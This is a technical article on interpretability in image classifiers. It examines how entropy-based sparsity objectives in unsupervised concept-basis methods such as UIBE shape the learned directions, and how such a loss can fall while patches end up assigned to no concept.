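# Sparsity objectives and the faithfulness of learned concept bases in vision models

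## Concept directions, detectors and what it means for them to be faithful

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "kitchen" or "airport". It has many layers, and each layer turns the picture into a new array of numbers whose meaning nobody specified. One way to interpret such an array is to look for a *concept basis*, a set of directions in the layer's feature space that each stand for one visual concept, such as "sky" or "wheel". Researchers first learned these directions from images in which people had labelled every pixel. A newer group of methods uses no labels and instead requires each small patch of an image to activate only a few directions, a property known as sparsity. Sparsity is easy to impose, but a basis can be sparse without capturing any concept. This raises the question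 of whether such a basis is faithful, a term people use in several senses.

### Patch embeddings and directions

Most networks in this literature are convolutional, meaning that each layer slides one set of small filters across the whole image. The output is a grid with one number per filter at each position. The numbers at a single position form a *patch embedding*, a vector that describes the patch of the image around that position. (Some papers confusingly call the position a pixel, though it corresponds to a large area of the picture.) In ResNet-50, a standard classifier, the last block outputs a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, so one photograph gives 49 points in a 2,048-dimensional space.

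The working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in this space. If $w$ is a vector of length 1, the inner product $w \cdot x$ measures how far an embedding $x$ extends along $w$. A good direction for "sky" gives high values for patches of sky and low values for everything else. The main evidence that such directions exist comes from linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a layer's output while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a probe at each stage of ResNet-50 to predict the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error was 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.76 about halfway through the network and 0.31 at the last block. The steady improvement before the final layer was somewhat surprising, because training directly pushes only the final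 layer to make the classes linearly separable. These probes pooled each channel over the grid and predicted labels for whole images, so they provide only indirect evidence about single patches.

A successful probe shows that information about a concept is linearly available, but not that the network organises its features around that concept. Alain and Bengio noticed that the random layers of a small digit-recognition network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue more generally that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth target from a random network with enough features. In their simulation, which had two known underlying variables, random networks about 100 units wide allowed near-perfect recovery. Random and trained networks differed when they reversed the regression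 and predicted the features from the variables. At a width of 1,024, the two variables accounted for 99% of the variance in the features of a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but only about 20% in a random one. Six pretrained vision transformers fell in between.

Even if a concept can be separated in a model's embeddings, it may not have a single direction there, despite having a single English name. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested 46 vision models on whether a change such as "two" to "three" moves the embedding the same way each time. Within one kind of image (dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits or spheres), it found a consistent direction in every case. Across kinds, the direction carried over in 46.9% of cases, and for "dry" to "wet" in 18.3%. This study also used one embedding per image, so the numbers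 may differ for patches.

### Detectors and bases

A *concept detector* turns a direction into a yes-or-no judgement about a patch. It consists of a direction $w_i$, a bias $b_i$ and the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The detector's confidence that patch $p$ contains concept $i$ is

$$y_{p,i} = \sigma(w_i \cdot x_p - b_i).$$

With a bias of 1, a patch whose inner product is 3 gets a confidence of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, and a patch whose inner product is 0 gets $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. The confidence is 0.5 where $w_i \cdot x_p = b_i$, so the usual threshold of 0.5 defines a flat boundary in feature space with the concept on one side. The length of $w_i$ sets how steeply the confidence rises across that boundary. Methods that fix the length at 1 control this steepness by dividing $w_i \cdot x_p - b_i$ by an extra learned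 number, the margin. A patch counts as *assigned* when at least one detector gives it a confidence above 0.5.

The set of detector directions for a layer is its concept basis. The term is loose, because a concept basis for a 512-dimensional layer can have more or fewer than the 512 independent vectors that linear algebra requires. The *natural basis* consists of the layer's own channels, each taken as a direction. It does not have to be learned and is the usual baseline.

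### Learning directions with and without labels

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard supervised method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. They used about 30,000 images with pixel labels for 660 kinds of object and part. They shrank each label mask to the size of the layer's grid, so that every patch embedding had labels, and then trained a separate logistic classifier for each concept. Any given concept is absent from most patches, so they used twenty negative examples for each positive one and retrained five times on the negatives that the classifier got most wrong. The detectors reached a mean average precision (a score up to 1 for ranking patches with the concept above patches without it) of 0.625 on AlexNet, an early network, and 0.804 on ResNet-50. These results are much more direct evidence for patch-level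 concept directions than whole-image probes can give.

The network's last layer scores each class with a weight vector. The next step, the "decomposition" in the method's name, rewrites that vector as a sum of a few concept directions with positive coefficients, plus a residual that the concepts do not cover. For one picture that the network classified as "topiary garden", the score broke down into 21% hedge, 8% palm and several smaller contributions, with 46% left in the residual.

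Labelling every pixel takes a lot of work, which has to be repeated for each new domain, such as medical scans. It also limits the search to concepts that someone thought to label. An unsupervised method needs another property to optimise. The one relevant here is sparsity, because a good basis should detect only a handful of its hundreds of concepts in each patch. For example, if a basis has accurate detectors for car, plane, sky, red and white, a patch on the door of a red car should activate only "car" and "red". Unsupervised methods therefore search for directions and biases that make the outputs sparse, usually with an entropy penalty, but sparse outputs don't guarantee a good basis.

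Three successive methods take this route. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) introduced UIBE, which looks for a rotation of the feature space under which each patch activates few detectors. *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) introduced CBE, which adds a loss that steers the directions towards those that affect the classifier's predictions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) introduced EDDP, which drops the rotation constraint and learns two directions per concept, one for reading the concept from an embedding and one along which the network writes it.

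### Giving a direction a name

A direction learned without labels has no name. One can guess a name from the patches that activate it most, but for measurement nearly everyone uses the procedure that *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced for single channels. This procedure needs a labelled dataset, but only for the naming. *Network Dissection* uses Broden, which merges five existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

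The procedure treats each channel as if someone had built it to segment images:

1. Record the channel's activation at every position in the dataset and find the level that only the top 0.5% exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label mask and keep the area above that level. This gives the detector's own mask.
3. Compare that mask with the labelled region for every concept, using *intersection over union* (IoU): the area that the two share, summed over images, divided by the area that either covers.
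4. Name the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector only if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

The cut-off of 0.04 is low, since a mask and a labelled region of equal size reach that IoU when they share less than 8% of their area. But the top-0.5% rule in the first step also limits how high the score can go. If a concept covers a tenth of all positions, a mask covering 0.5% of them can reach an IoU of at most about 0.05, even if it lies entirely inside the labelled region. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many detectors a network has but leaves the ranking of networks stable. UIBE's detectors use their learned biases in place of the top-0.5% rule, while the natural basis keeps the rule, so comparing the two partly compares their thresholds.

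People agree with the automatic names fairly well in a network's later layers but poorly in its early ones. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names that other people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, largely because Broden has too few words for simple patterns. At any layer, a detector for a sensible concept scores badly if Broden doesn't include that concept.

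Network Dissection also largely settled whether the choice of basis matters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had found that the images that most activate a random direction are as coherent as those for a single unit, which suggested that no basis is special. But when Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts they detected fell by 80%. The rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer could undo it, so only interpretability was lost. Their result deserves more weight because they scored each direction over a whole dataset, whereas Szegedy and colleagues judged a few extreme images by eye. It leaves open whether some other rotation does better than the natural basis, a possibility that UIBE tries to exploit.

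To compare whole bases, Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) defined two scores that don't depend on a single IoU threshold. The researchers name each detector using one part of Broden and measure its IoU on another. *S1* counts the detectors whose IoU passes a threshold and adds up that count over all thresholds from 0 to 1. *S2* does the same with the number of distinct names among the detectors that pass.

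Take a toy basis of three detectors. Two of them are named "sky", with IoUs of 0.30 and 0.20, and one is named "wheel", with 0.10. For thresholds up to 0.10 all three detectors pass, with two names between them. From 0.10 to 0.20 only the two sky detectors pass, and from 0.20 to 0.30 only the better one. So

$$S_1 = 0.1 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.6, \qquad S_2 = 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.4.$$

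S1 is the sum of all the IoUs, and S2 is the sum of the best IoU for each name. The weaker sky detector adds 0.2 to S1 and nothing to S2. Neither score is divided by the number of detectors, so S1 in particular tends to be higher for larger bases, even when the extra detectors all detect "sky".

### Three meanings of "faithful"

S1 and S2 both measure agreement with human labels, which is only one of the things people mean when they call a basis faithful. It helps to separate three questions.

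*Assignment* means that patches get a confident detection. The usual measure is coverage, the share of patches on which at least one detector fires. *Agreement* means that the named concept is present when its detector fires, which precision and IoU measure. *Use* means that the network's predictions depend on the direction. Testing this requires pushing embeddings along the direction and observing the output.

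A basis can easily do well on one measure and badly on another. A single detector with a very low bias fires on every patch, so it has full coverage but identifies nothing. A detector that fires on only ten patches in the whole dataset, all of them wheels, has perfect precision but covers almost none of the data. Real bases can also do well on some measures and badly on others. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) compared several bases of 512 directions each on a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained to recognise scenes. One basis came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. Influence runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a push along a direction raises or lowers the probability of a class.

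| Basis | Coverage | Precision | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural basis | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| PCA | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| EDDP (unconstrained variant) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

PCA covers far more patches than the natural basis and has the most influence of the three, but its detectors are wrong about their named concept three times out of four. EDDP has the best coverage and precision but the least influence, so which basis ranks first depends on the metric.

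A layer can carry information about a concept that later layers don't use, so a detector can be accurate even when the concept doesn't affect the network's output. This is probably the easiest failure to miss, because the detector's accuracy is so convincing. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of networks that tell individual animals apart, makes this point about linear probes and treats intervention as the stronger test. The CBE paper makes the same criticism of UIBE, whose directions may be unrelated to the classifier's predictions.

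Even a large set of accurate detectors can leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. On ResNet-50, where Interpretable Basis Decomposition had its best detectors, the residual averaged 65.9% across explanations. Some of the residual is presumably due to concepts missing from Broden. Zhou and colleagues doubted that a bigger dictionary would remove all of it, since a network's decisions may depend on visual features that don't match any human concept.

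## How an entropy penalty on normalised outputs shapes the basis

UIBE starts from the outputs an accurate basis would give. With the five detectors from the earlier example (car, plane, sky, red and white), the patch on the red car's door should give the thresholded outputs (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), and a patch on a white plane (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). In the UIBE paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues explain the zeros by sorting the concepts into mutually exclusive groups. A patch shows a car, a plane or the sky, and it is either red or white, so only one detector in each group should fire.

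They then reverse this reasoning and search for directions that give sparse outputs, hoping that these will turn out to be concepts. The reasoning assumes that the network has separated its concepts linearly.

### From an embedding to an entropy

The method takes a trained network, leaves its weights alone, and records the patch embeddings at one layer for a set of unlabelled images. Let the layer have $D$ channels and the basis $I$ detectors, with $I \le D$. The experiments use $I = D$, which is 512 for ResNet18. The loss then takes six steps to compute:

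1. Project each embedding onto each direction: $z_{p,i} = w_i \cdot x_p$. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
2. Standardise each projection, using its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ over the patches: $\tilde z_{p,i} = (z_{p,i} - \mu_i)/s_i$.
3. Subtract a bias, divide by a margin and apply the sigmoid, which gives the raw confidence: $y_{p,i} = \sigma\big((\tilde z_{p,i} - b)/M\big)$.
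4. Divide by the patch's total, which gives the normalised outputs: $q_{p,i} = y_{p,i} / \sum_j y_{p,j}$.
5. Take the entropy of the normalised outputs in bits: $H_p = -\sum_i q_{p,i} \log_2 q_{p,i}$.
6. Average over all patches: $\mathcal{L}^s = \mathbb{E}_p[H_p]$. This is the sparsity loss.

All detectors share one bias $b$ and one margin $M$, which is possible because standardisation puts every projection on the same scale. Undoing the standardisation afterwards gives each detector its own values in the original space, $b_i = \mu_i + s_i b$ and $M_i = s_i M$. Sharing reduces the number of parameters, but it also places every threshold the same number of standard deviations above its mean. With $b = 2$, for instance, Cantelli's inequality implies that no detector can fire on more than a fifth of the patches, whatever the distribution of its projections. This limit is less suitable for concepts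 that often cover much of an image, such as "sky", than for smaller ones, such as "wheel".

Entropy measures how evenly the outputs are spread across the detectors. It is 0 when one detector has all of the output, and $\log_2 k$ when $k$ detectors share it equally. Suppose the patch on the car door gets confidences of 0.95 for "car", 0.90 for "red" and 0.05 for each of the other three concepts. The total is 2.0, so the normalised outputs are 0.475 for "car", 0.45 for "red" and 0.025 for each of the others, and the entropy is about 1.43 bits. Five equal outputs would give $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, and perfect detection of both concepts would give 1 bit.

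The entropy loss therefore penalises even perfect detection when a patch has several correct labels. Describing UIBE later in the CBE paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues write that a patch has one label or a few out of many, but the loss reaches zero only when a patch has a single active detector. A correct description of the black cat's front leg in Broden ("cat", "leg" and "black") has an entropy of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and dropping two of the three correct labels would reduce it to zero. Entropy therefore captures the original observation slightly wrongly, and the error is largest for patches with many correct labels.

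### What a rotation changes

Training starts from the natural basis and runs for 300 passes over the data. It adjusts the directions along with $b$ and a number $t$, which sets the margin as $M = 1/t^2$ to keep it positive. The directions stay orthogonal, so adjusting them amounts to rotating the axes of the feature space.

In two dimensions a rotation has only one angle, so both axes turn together. For a patch with embedding (3, 3), with $b = 2$, $M = 0.5$ and no standardisation, the first axis turns towards the embedding.

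| Rotation | Projections | Raw confidences | Normalised outputs | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 4.10, 1.10 | 0.99, 0.14 | 0.87, 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 45° | 4.24, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.13 |

Before the rotation, both detectors fire on the patch. After the axes rotate by 45 degrees, the first axis points straight at the embedding, and only its detector fires. The embedding hasn't moved and its length is still 4.24, but all of that length is now in the first coordinate.

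A rotation can always align one patch with an axis, but it can't always align every patch in a population. If a second cluster lies around (−3, 3), the same rotation gives it projections of 0 and 4.24, so the second detector fires. The rotation separates the two clusters because they are at right angles. If they were 60 degrees apart, pointing the first axis at one cluster would give the other projections of about 2.12 and 3.67. Both exceed the bias of 2, so both detectors would fire. A rotation can therefore reveal concepts only to the extent that the network already stores them in roughly perpendicular directions.

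### The pressure on weak detectors

With hundreds of detectors, small confidences affect the entropy far more than in the two-dimensional picture. If one detector has a confidence of 1.0 and all the others have 0.01, the entropy in a basis of five is about 0.3 bits. In a basis of 512, the other 511 confidences add up to 5.11, about five times the strong detector's. The strong detector's share of the total falls to 0.16, and the entropy rises to 8.2 bits, close to the maximum of 9.

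| Confidence of each weak detector | Share of the strong detector | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equal detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 8.2 | about 290 |
| 0.001 | 0.66 | 4.0 | about 16 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.7 | about 1.6 |

The last column is $2^{H}$, the number of equally active detectors that would have the same entropy. With a threshold of 0.5, all three rows would look identical, because exactly one detector fires in each. The loss therefore requires much more than sparse detections, since hundreds of detectors must also output almost zero on a patch unrelated to them.

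The derivative of the entropy shows where the pressure falls:

$$\frac{\partial H_p}{\partial y_{p,j}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i y_{p,i}} \left( H_p + \log_2 q_{p,j} \right).$$

This is positive when $q_{p,j} < 2^{-H_p}$ and negative when $q_{p,j} > 2^{-H_p}$, so gradient descent on the confidences would lower every detector whose share is below this threshold and raise every detector above it. In the first row of the table, the threshold is about 1/290, or 0.0035. The weak detectors have shares of 0.0016, so they go down, and the strong one goes up. As the entropy falls during training, the threshold rises, and gradient descent starts to lower detectors with intermediate confidences too.

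UIBE starts far from this state. Initially $t = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, which gives $M = 4$ and a very flat sigmoid. A detector at its mean has a confidence of 0.47, and one that is three standard deviations above its mean has only 0.65. Every patch starts with an entropy just under 9 bits. To bring a detector at its mean down to 0.0001, the ratio $b/M$ must rise from 0.125 to about 9.2, for example with $b = 2.8$ and $M = 0.3$.

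Low entropy depends on the directions as well as on a steep sigmoid. With those values, a detector one standard deviation above its mean has a confidence of 0.0025, about 28 times its confidence at the mean. The directions should therefore give most patches projections near the mean and a few patches very high ones. Favouring such directions is probably the penalty's most useful effect, since a direction that separates a distinctive group of patches from the rest will have that kind of distribution.

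The full UIBE objective also contains a term equal to $1/M$, which favours a wide margin and so counteracts the steepening. In the EDDP paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that a large margin may conflict with sparsity. For example, at the initial $M$ of 4, a detector would still have a confidence of 0.33 at its mean even with a bias of 2.8.

### Why the directions are orthogonal

The entropy formula does not require the basis vectors to be orthogonal. Doumanoglou and colleagues add that requirement because of an argument about how pairs of concepts relate.

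The simplest case is two independent concepts, such as "car" and "red". Moving an embedding along "car" leaves its projection on "red" unchanged only if the two directions are at right angles. If they are 60 degrees apart, moving one unit along "car" adds $\cos 60° = 0.5$ to the projection on "red", so a patch that looks very much like a car can count as red whatever its colour. If they are more than 90 degrees apart, strong evidence for a car counts against red.

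One could object that the network itself may not separate the two concepts, perhaps because its training images contained many red cars. Doumanoglou and colleagues accept that the weights may encode such a bias, but reply that the concepts are then entangled, which makes the feature space less interpretable. Orthogonality is therefore partly a choice about what a readable basis should look like, and less a finding about the network. It also doesn't make the two projections statistically independent, since they will still correlate if most cars in the data are red.

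The researchers used gradient descent to spread $I$ directions in $D$ dimensions so that the smallest angle between any two was as large as possible (an approximate solution to the Tammes problem in geometry). With more than 64 directions, the result was close to orthogonal. This leaves little room for every pair to be more than 90 degrees apart, as one might expect for mutually exclusive concepts such as "car" and "tree", where evidence for one is evidence against the other.

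The squared length of a sum of $I$ unit vectors cannot be negative, so the average cosine over all pairs is at least $-1/(I-1)$. The smallest angle between any two vectors is therefore at most 120 degrees for three vectors, 90.9 degrees for 64 and 90.1 degrees for 512.

The calculated limit applies to a set of concepts that all exclude one another, but real concepts come in smaller exclusive groups. "Car", "plane" and "sky" could be 120 degrees apart in their own two-dimensional subspace, at right angles to all the colours. A 512-dimensional space has room for 256 such subspaces, which hold 768 directions. The packing experiment shows that orthogonality is a reasonable approximation for large exclusive groups, but it doesn't rule out better arrangements for small ones. Orthogonality also caps the basis at 512 directions, fewer than half of Broden's 1,197 concepts.

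The argument doesn't cover positively correlated concepts, as Doumanoglou and colleagues admit. A patch of a car door is also a patch of a car, so the directions for "car" and "car door" should presumably be less than 90 degrees apart. The researchers note that "car door" and "car wheel" exclude each other, so an orthogonal basis can represent the parts. But it can't properly represent the parts together with the whole. The entropy penalty makes this worse, because it is at least 1 bit for a patch that activates both "car" and "car door".

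They also tested their orthogonality hypothesis on bases learned from labels. They trained Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which does not constrain the angles between directions, on ResNet18 and on VGG16, an older convolutional network. Each basis had 660 directions in 512 dimensions. The mean angles were 85.67 and 88.23 degrees, which they took as support for the hypothesis.

These means are much weaker evidence than they look, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles between random directions in $p$ dimensions cluster around 90 degrees, with a spread of about $1/\sqrt{p-2}$ radians, or 2.5 degrees for 512 dimensions. Their results on extreme angles also give an estimate of the smallest and largest angles expected among 660 random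 directions.

| Directions | Mean angle | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ResNet18 | 85.67° | 3.77° | 45.5° | 99.5° |
| Supervised, VGG16 | 88.23° | 2.84° | 57.71° | 100.0° |
| Random (theory) | 90° | 2.5° | about 79° | about 101° |

The supervised bases are slightly less orthogonal than random ones. Their largest angles are no larger than chance would produce, which fits the claim that exclusive concepts don't spread far beyond 90 degrees. But their smallest angles are far below what chance would produce, so some pairs of labelled concepts share much of their direction. These are probably related pairs like "car" and "car door", although the published statistics don't identify them. EDDP later dropped the constraint.

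### Entropy among other measures of sparsity

Entropy is one of many ways to measure sparsity. The most literal is the L0 norm, which counts nonzero entries. A sigmoid never reaches exactly zero, so the L0 norm of the detectors' 512 confidences is always 512. Counting only the entries above a small threshold would fix that, but gradient descent can't minimise such a count because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

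The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, which for confidences is their total. It is easy to optimise, and sparse autoencoders often use it. However, Yang, Wen and Li (2019) point out in *DeepHoyer* that it shrinks all entries at the same rate. Applied to a patch, an L1 penalty would push down the confidence of the one correct detector as strongly as that of each of the 511 irrelevant ones, and it would be lowest when every detector outputs zero.

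Yang and colleagues were pruning the weights of neural networks, and they wanted a measure with L1's usable gradients and L0's indifference to scale. They chose the square of the L1 norm divided by the square of the L2 norm (the ordinary Euclidean length):

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |w_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This runs from 1, when only one entry is non-zero, to the number of entries, when all are equal. Minimising it acts much like minimising entropy. Entries smaller in magnitude than $\sum_i w_i^2 / \sum_i |w_i|$ move towards zero, and larger ones move away from it. On a small digit-recognition network, this penalty cut the number of non-zero weights from 266,200 to 4,600 while accuracy stayed at 98.4%. The best earlier method in the comparison left 6,400.

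Entropy gives more weight to many small values than the norm ratio does. For one detector at 1.0 and 511 at 0.01, the squared ratio is about 36, while the entropy's equivalent number is about 290. Squaring makes the small values contribute almost nothing to the sum in the denominator, so the strong detector dominates the ratio sooner. Entropy therefore continues to penalise weak detectors at levels where a norm ratio has nearly stopped. When the weak detectors are at 0.001, the squared ratio is 2.3 and the entropy's equivalent number is 16.

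Entropy also needs the division in step 4. Huang and Tran (2017), in *Sparse Signal Recovery via Generalized Entropy Functions Minimization*, studied entropy as a penalty for reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements and noted that it fails to promote sparsity when the entries don't sum to 1. This is because the term $-y \log_2 y$ is zero at both $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, so without the division, a patch on which all 512 detectors fired with full confidence would get a perfect score. After the division, the same patch gets the worst possible score, 9 bits.

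Huang and Tran also proved that the normalised version leads to sparse solutions. Entropy is strictly concave in the normalised values, so its minima lie on the boundary of the allowed region, where some entries are exactly zero. UIBE's sigmoids can only approach that boundary. The result also applies only to the outputs of a single patch, so it doesn't guarantee that one rotation can make every patch sparse at once.

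*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) compares fifteen measures more systematically, testing them against six criteria. Most of the criteria come from the economics of inequality, where a sparse vector corresponds to a society in which a few people own nearly everything. The table below includes four of these measures, including the Hoyer measure, a version of the L1/L2 ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The entropy column follows from UIBE's own formula, with lower entropy counting as higher sparsity, because the entropies that Hurley and Rickard tested either square the entries or leave out the normalisation.

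| Criterion | L0 | L1 | Hoyer | Gini | UIBE's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: moving some value from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Scaling: multiplying all entries by a constant changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide: adding a constant to all entries lowers sparsity | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning: duplicating the whole vector changes nothing | no | no | no | yes | no |
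| Bill Gates: making one large enough entry larger still raises sparsity | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies: adding a zero entry raises sparsity | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index, the usual measure of wealth inequality, met all six criteria. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* that a ratio of norms can also meet them if it is multiplied by a suitable power of the number of entries in the vector. For a vector $w$ with $d$ entries, their index with the L1 and L2 norms is $1 - \|w\|_1 / (\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|_2)$.

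Entropy fails the cloning and babies criteria because it doesn't correct for the length of the vector. Subtracting it from its maximum, $\log_2 I$, fixes both failures. Duplicating a vector, for example, adds exactly 1 bit to both the entropy and the maximum, so the difference stays the same. The corrected measure, $\log_2 I - H_p$, meets all six criteria. UIBE fixes the number of detectors in advance, which makes $\log_2 I$ a constant, so minimising $H_p$ is the same as maximising the corrected measure, and UIBE's penalty is about as good a measure of sparsity as any by Hurley and Rickard's criteria.

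Hurley and Rickard justify the scaling criterion by saying that "relative wealth is important, not absolute wealth". Dalton, who proposed the original principles in 1920, thought that multiplying everyone's wealth by a constant should reduce inequality, but later writers revised this. Diao and colleagues explain that the criterion also forces the use of a ratio. Any single norm grows with the vector, but dividing one norm by another cancels the growth. Dividing the confidences by their sum has the same effect in UIBE.

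Ignoring scale is harmless when another part of the problem determines it. In Huang and Tran's setting, the recovered signal must reproduce the measurements, and in Yang and colleagues' pruning, the network must still classify digits correctly. The sparsity loss has no such constraint. A detector's absolute confidence determines whether it reports a concept, but confidences of 0.9 and 0.09 can lead to the same normalised output, so a patch can have low entropy without being assigned to any concept.

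## When outputs look sparse but no concept is assigned

In the UIBE paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues illustrate this fault with two patches. The first has one strong detector and several weak ones, and the second has the same outputs multiplied by 0.35. With three detectors, the numbers might look like this:

| Patch | Raw confidences | Normalised outputs | Entropy (bits) | Detectors above 0.5 |
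|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.335 | 1 |
| Multiplied by 0.35 | 0.33, 0.011, 0.007 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.335 | 0 |

Multiplying every raw confidence $y_i$ by the same positive $c$ does not change the normalised outputs, because $c\,y_i / \sum_j c\,y_j = y_i / \sum_j y_j$. The same normalised outputs can therefore come from raw confidences whose maximum is anywhere between 0 and 1, so their entropy cannot be used to tell whether the patch is assigned to a concept.

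The normalised output of 0.95 is one detector's share of the total across detectors, not the probability that the patch shows the concept. Each detector is a separate yes-or-no classifier, so the raw confidence of 0.33 in the second row means that the patch probably does not show the concept.

A few unassigned patches aren't necessarily a problem, since a basis of 512 concepts may lack the right one for a patch of blurred background. But it's also possible for every patch to be unassigned, in which case the basis detects nothing and still has a low sparsity loss.

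### How a higher bias lowers the entropy

Multiplying by 0.35 is a thought experiment, and no single parameter of the detectors does it. To get from the first row to the second, the *logit* (the number inside the sigmoid) would have to fall by 3.6 for the strong detector and by only about 1.1 for the weak ones. But raising UIBE's shared bias $b$ subtracts the same amount from every logit.

For the weak detectors this makes little difference, because the sigmoid is nearly exponential far below zero ($\sigma(t) \approx e^t$), so subtracting a constant from the logit multiplies the output by a constant. Once all the logits are well below zero, raising the bias shrinks every output by almost the same factor. Before they get that low, raising the bias also lowers the entropy. The table gives an example for a patch whose three logits start at 2, −2 and −3. Its figures are calculated from UIBE's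 published formula, not measured in a training run.

| Logits lowered by | Raw confidences | Share of the strongest | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.047 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.73, 0.047, 0.018 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.018, 0.0067 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.27, 0.0067, 0.0025 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.05, 0.0009, 0.0003 | 0.97 | 0.19 |

The patch is no longer assigned to a concept once the logits have fallen by 2, but the entropy keeps falling. At a shift of 5, the entropy is a quarter of its original value, and the strongest detector has a confidence of only 0.05.

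The reason is that a strong detector starts on the flat upper part of the sigmoid. The first unit of shift costs it 17% of its confidence and costs the weak detectors about 60% of theirs, so its share of the total grows. The same thing happens on any patch. Writing $\beta = b/M$ for the amount that the bias subtracts from each logit, the derivative of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH_p}{d\beta} = -\sum_i q_{p,i}\,(y_{p,i} - \bar y_p)\,\log_2 q_{p,i}, \qquad \bar y_p = \sum_i q_{p,i}\,y_{p,i}.$$

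The sum is the covariance between the raw confidences and the logarithms of the normalised outputs. Detectors with higher confidence also have higher normalised outputs, so the covariance is positive unless all the confidences are equal. Raising the bias while holding the directions and the margin fixed therefore lowers the entropy of almost every patch, so no finite value of $b$ minimises the sparsity loss.

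The gradient fades as the outputs shrink, because the covariance shrinks with them. In the example, the entropy approaches a limit of 0.186 bits, so increasing the shift beyond 5 gains almost nothing. But the patch loses its concept well before the shift reaches 5.

An example with three detectors understates how much entropy a higher bias can remove. Suppose that in a basis of 512 detectors, one has a logit of 4 and the other 511 have logits of −5. The strong detector has a confidence of 0.98, but the weak detectors' confidences sum to more than three times that, and the entropy is 7.8 bits. Lowering all the logits by 5 reduces the entropy to 1.1 bits and the top confidence to 0.27. The loss falls by 86%, but the patch loses a clear and correct detection.

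Patches with two correct labels are also at risk of being assigned no concept. Suppose "car" and "red" have standardised projections of 3.0 and 2.8 on the patch of the red car's door, with $b = 2$ and $M = 0.1$. Both detectors fire with confidence near 1, and the entropy is 1 bit. If $b$ rises to 4, neither fires, and the entropy falls to 0.53 bits. The sparsity loss alone is therefore lower when both concepts are missed than when both are found.

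It is less clear how far this would go in actual training. The published ablations of UIBE and EDDP do not include a run with the sparsity loss alone, or one that removes only the maximum activation loss. That loss is meant to prevent the fault by requiring the relatively strongest detectors to be confident in absolute terms too. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that it needed a higher weight than the sparsity loss (5.0 against 2.0), because a basis could satisfy the entropy criterion and still not be meaningful. This suggests they ran into the problem in practice, though they give no figures for it.

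Giving each detector its own bias, as EDDP does, doesn't remove the incentive, since all the biases can rise together. UIBE's margin term doesn't help either, because it depends only on $M$.

### The rescaling test

The example with the factor of 0.35 can be turned into a general test for any loss that someone proposes for learning a concept basis:

1. Record the raw confidences of every detector on a set of patches, after the sigmoid and before the normalisation.
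2. Choose a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.35, and multiply all the confidences of each patch by it.
3. Recompute the normalised outputs from the scaled confidences, and then recompute each term of the loss separately.
4. Count the detectors above 0.5 on each patch, before and after.
5. Note whether each term stayed the same, rose or fell.

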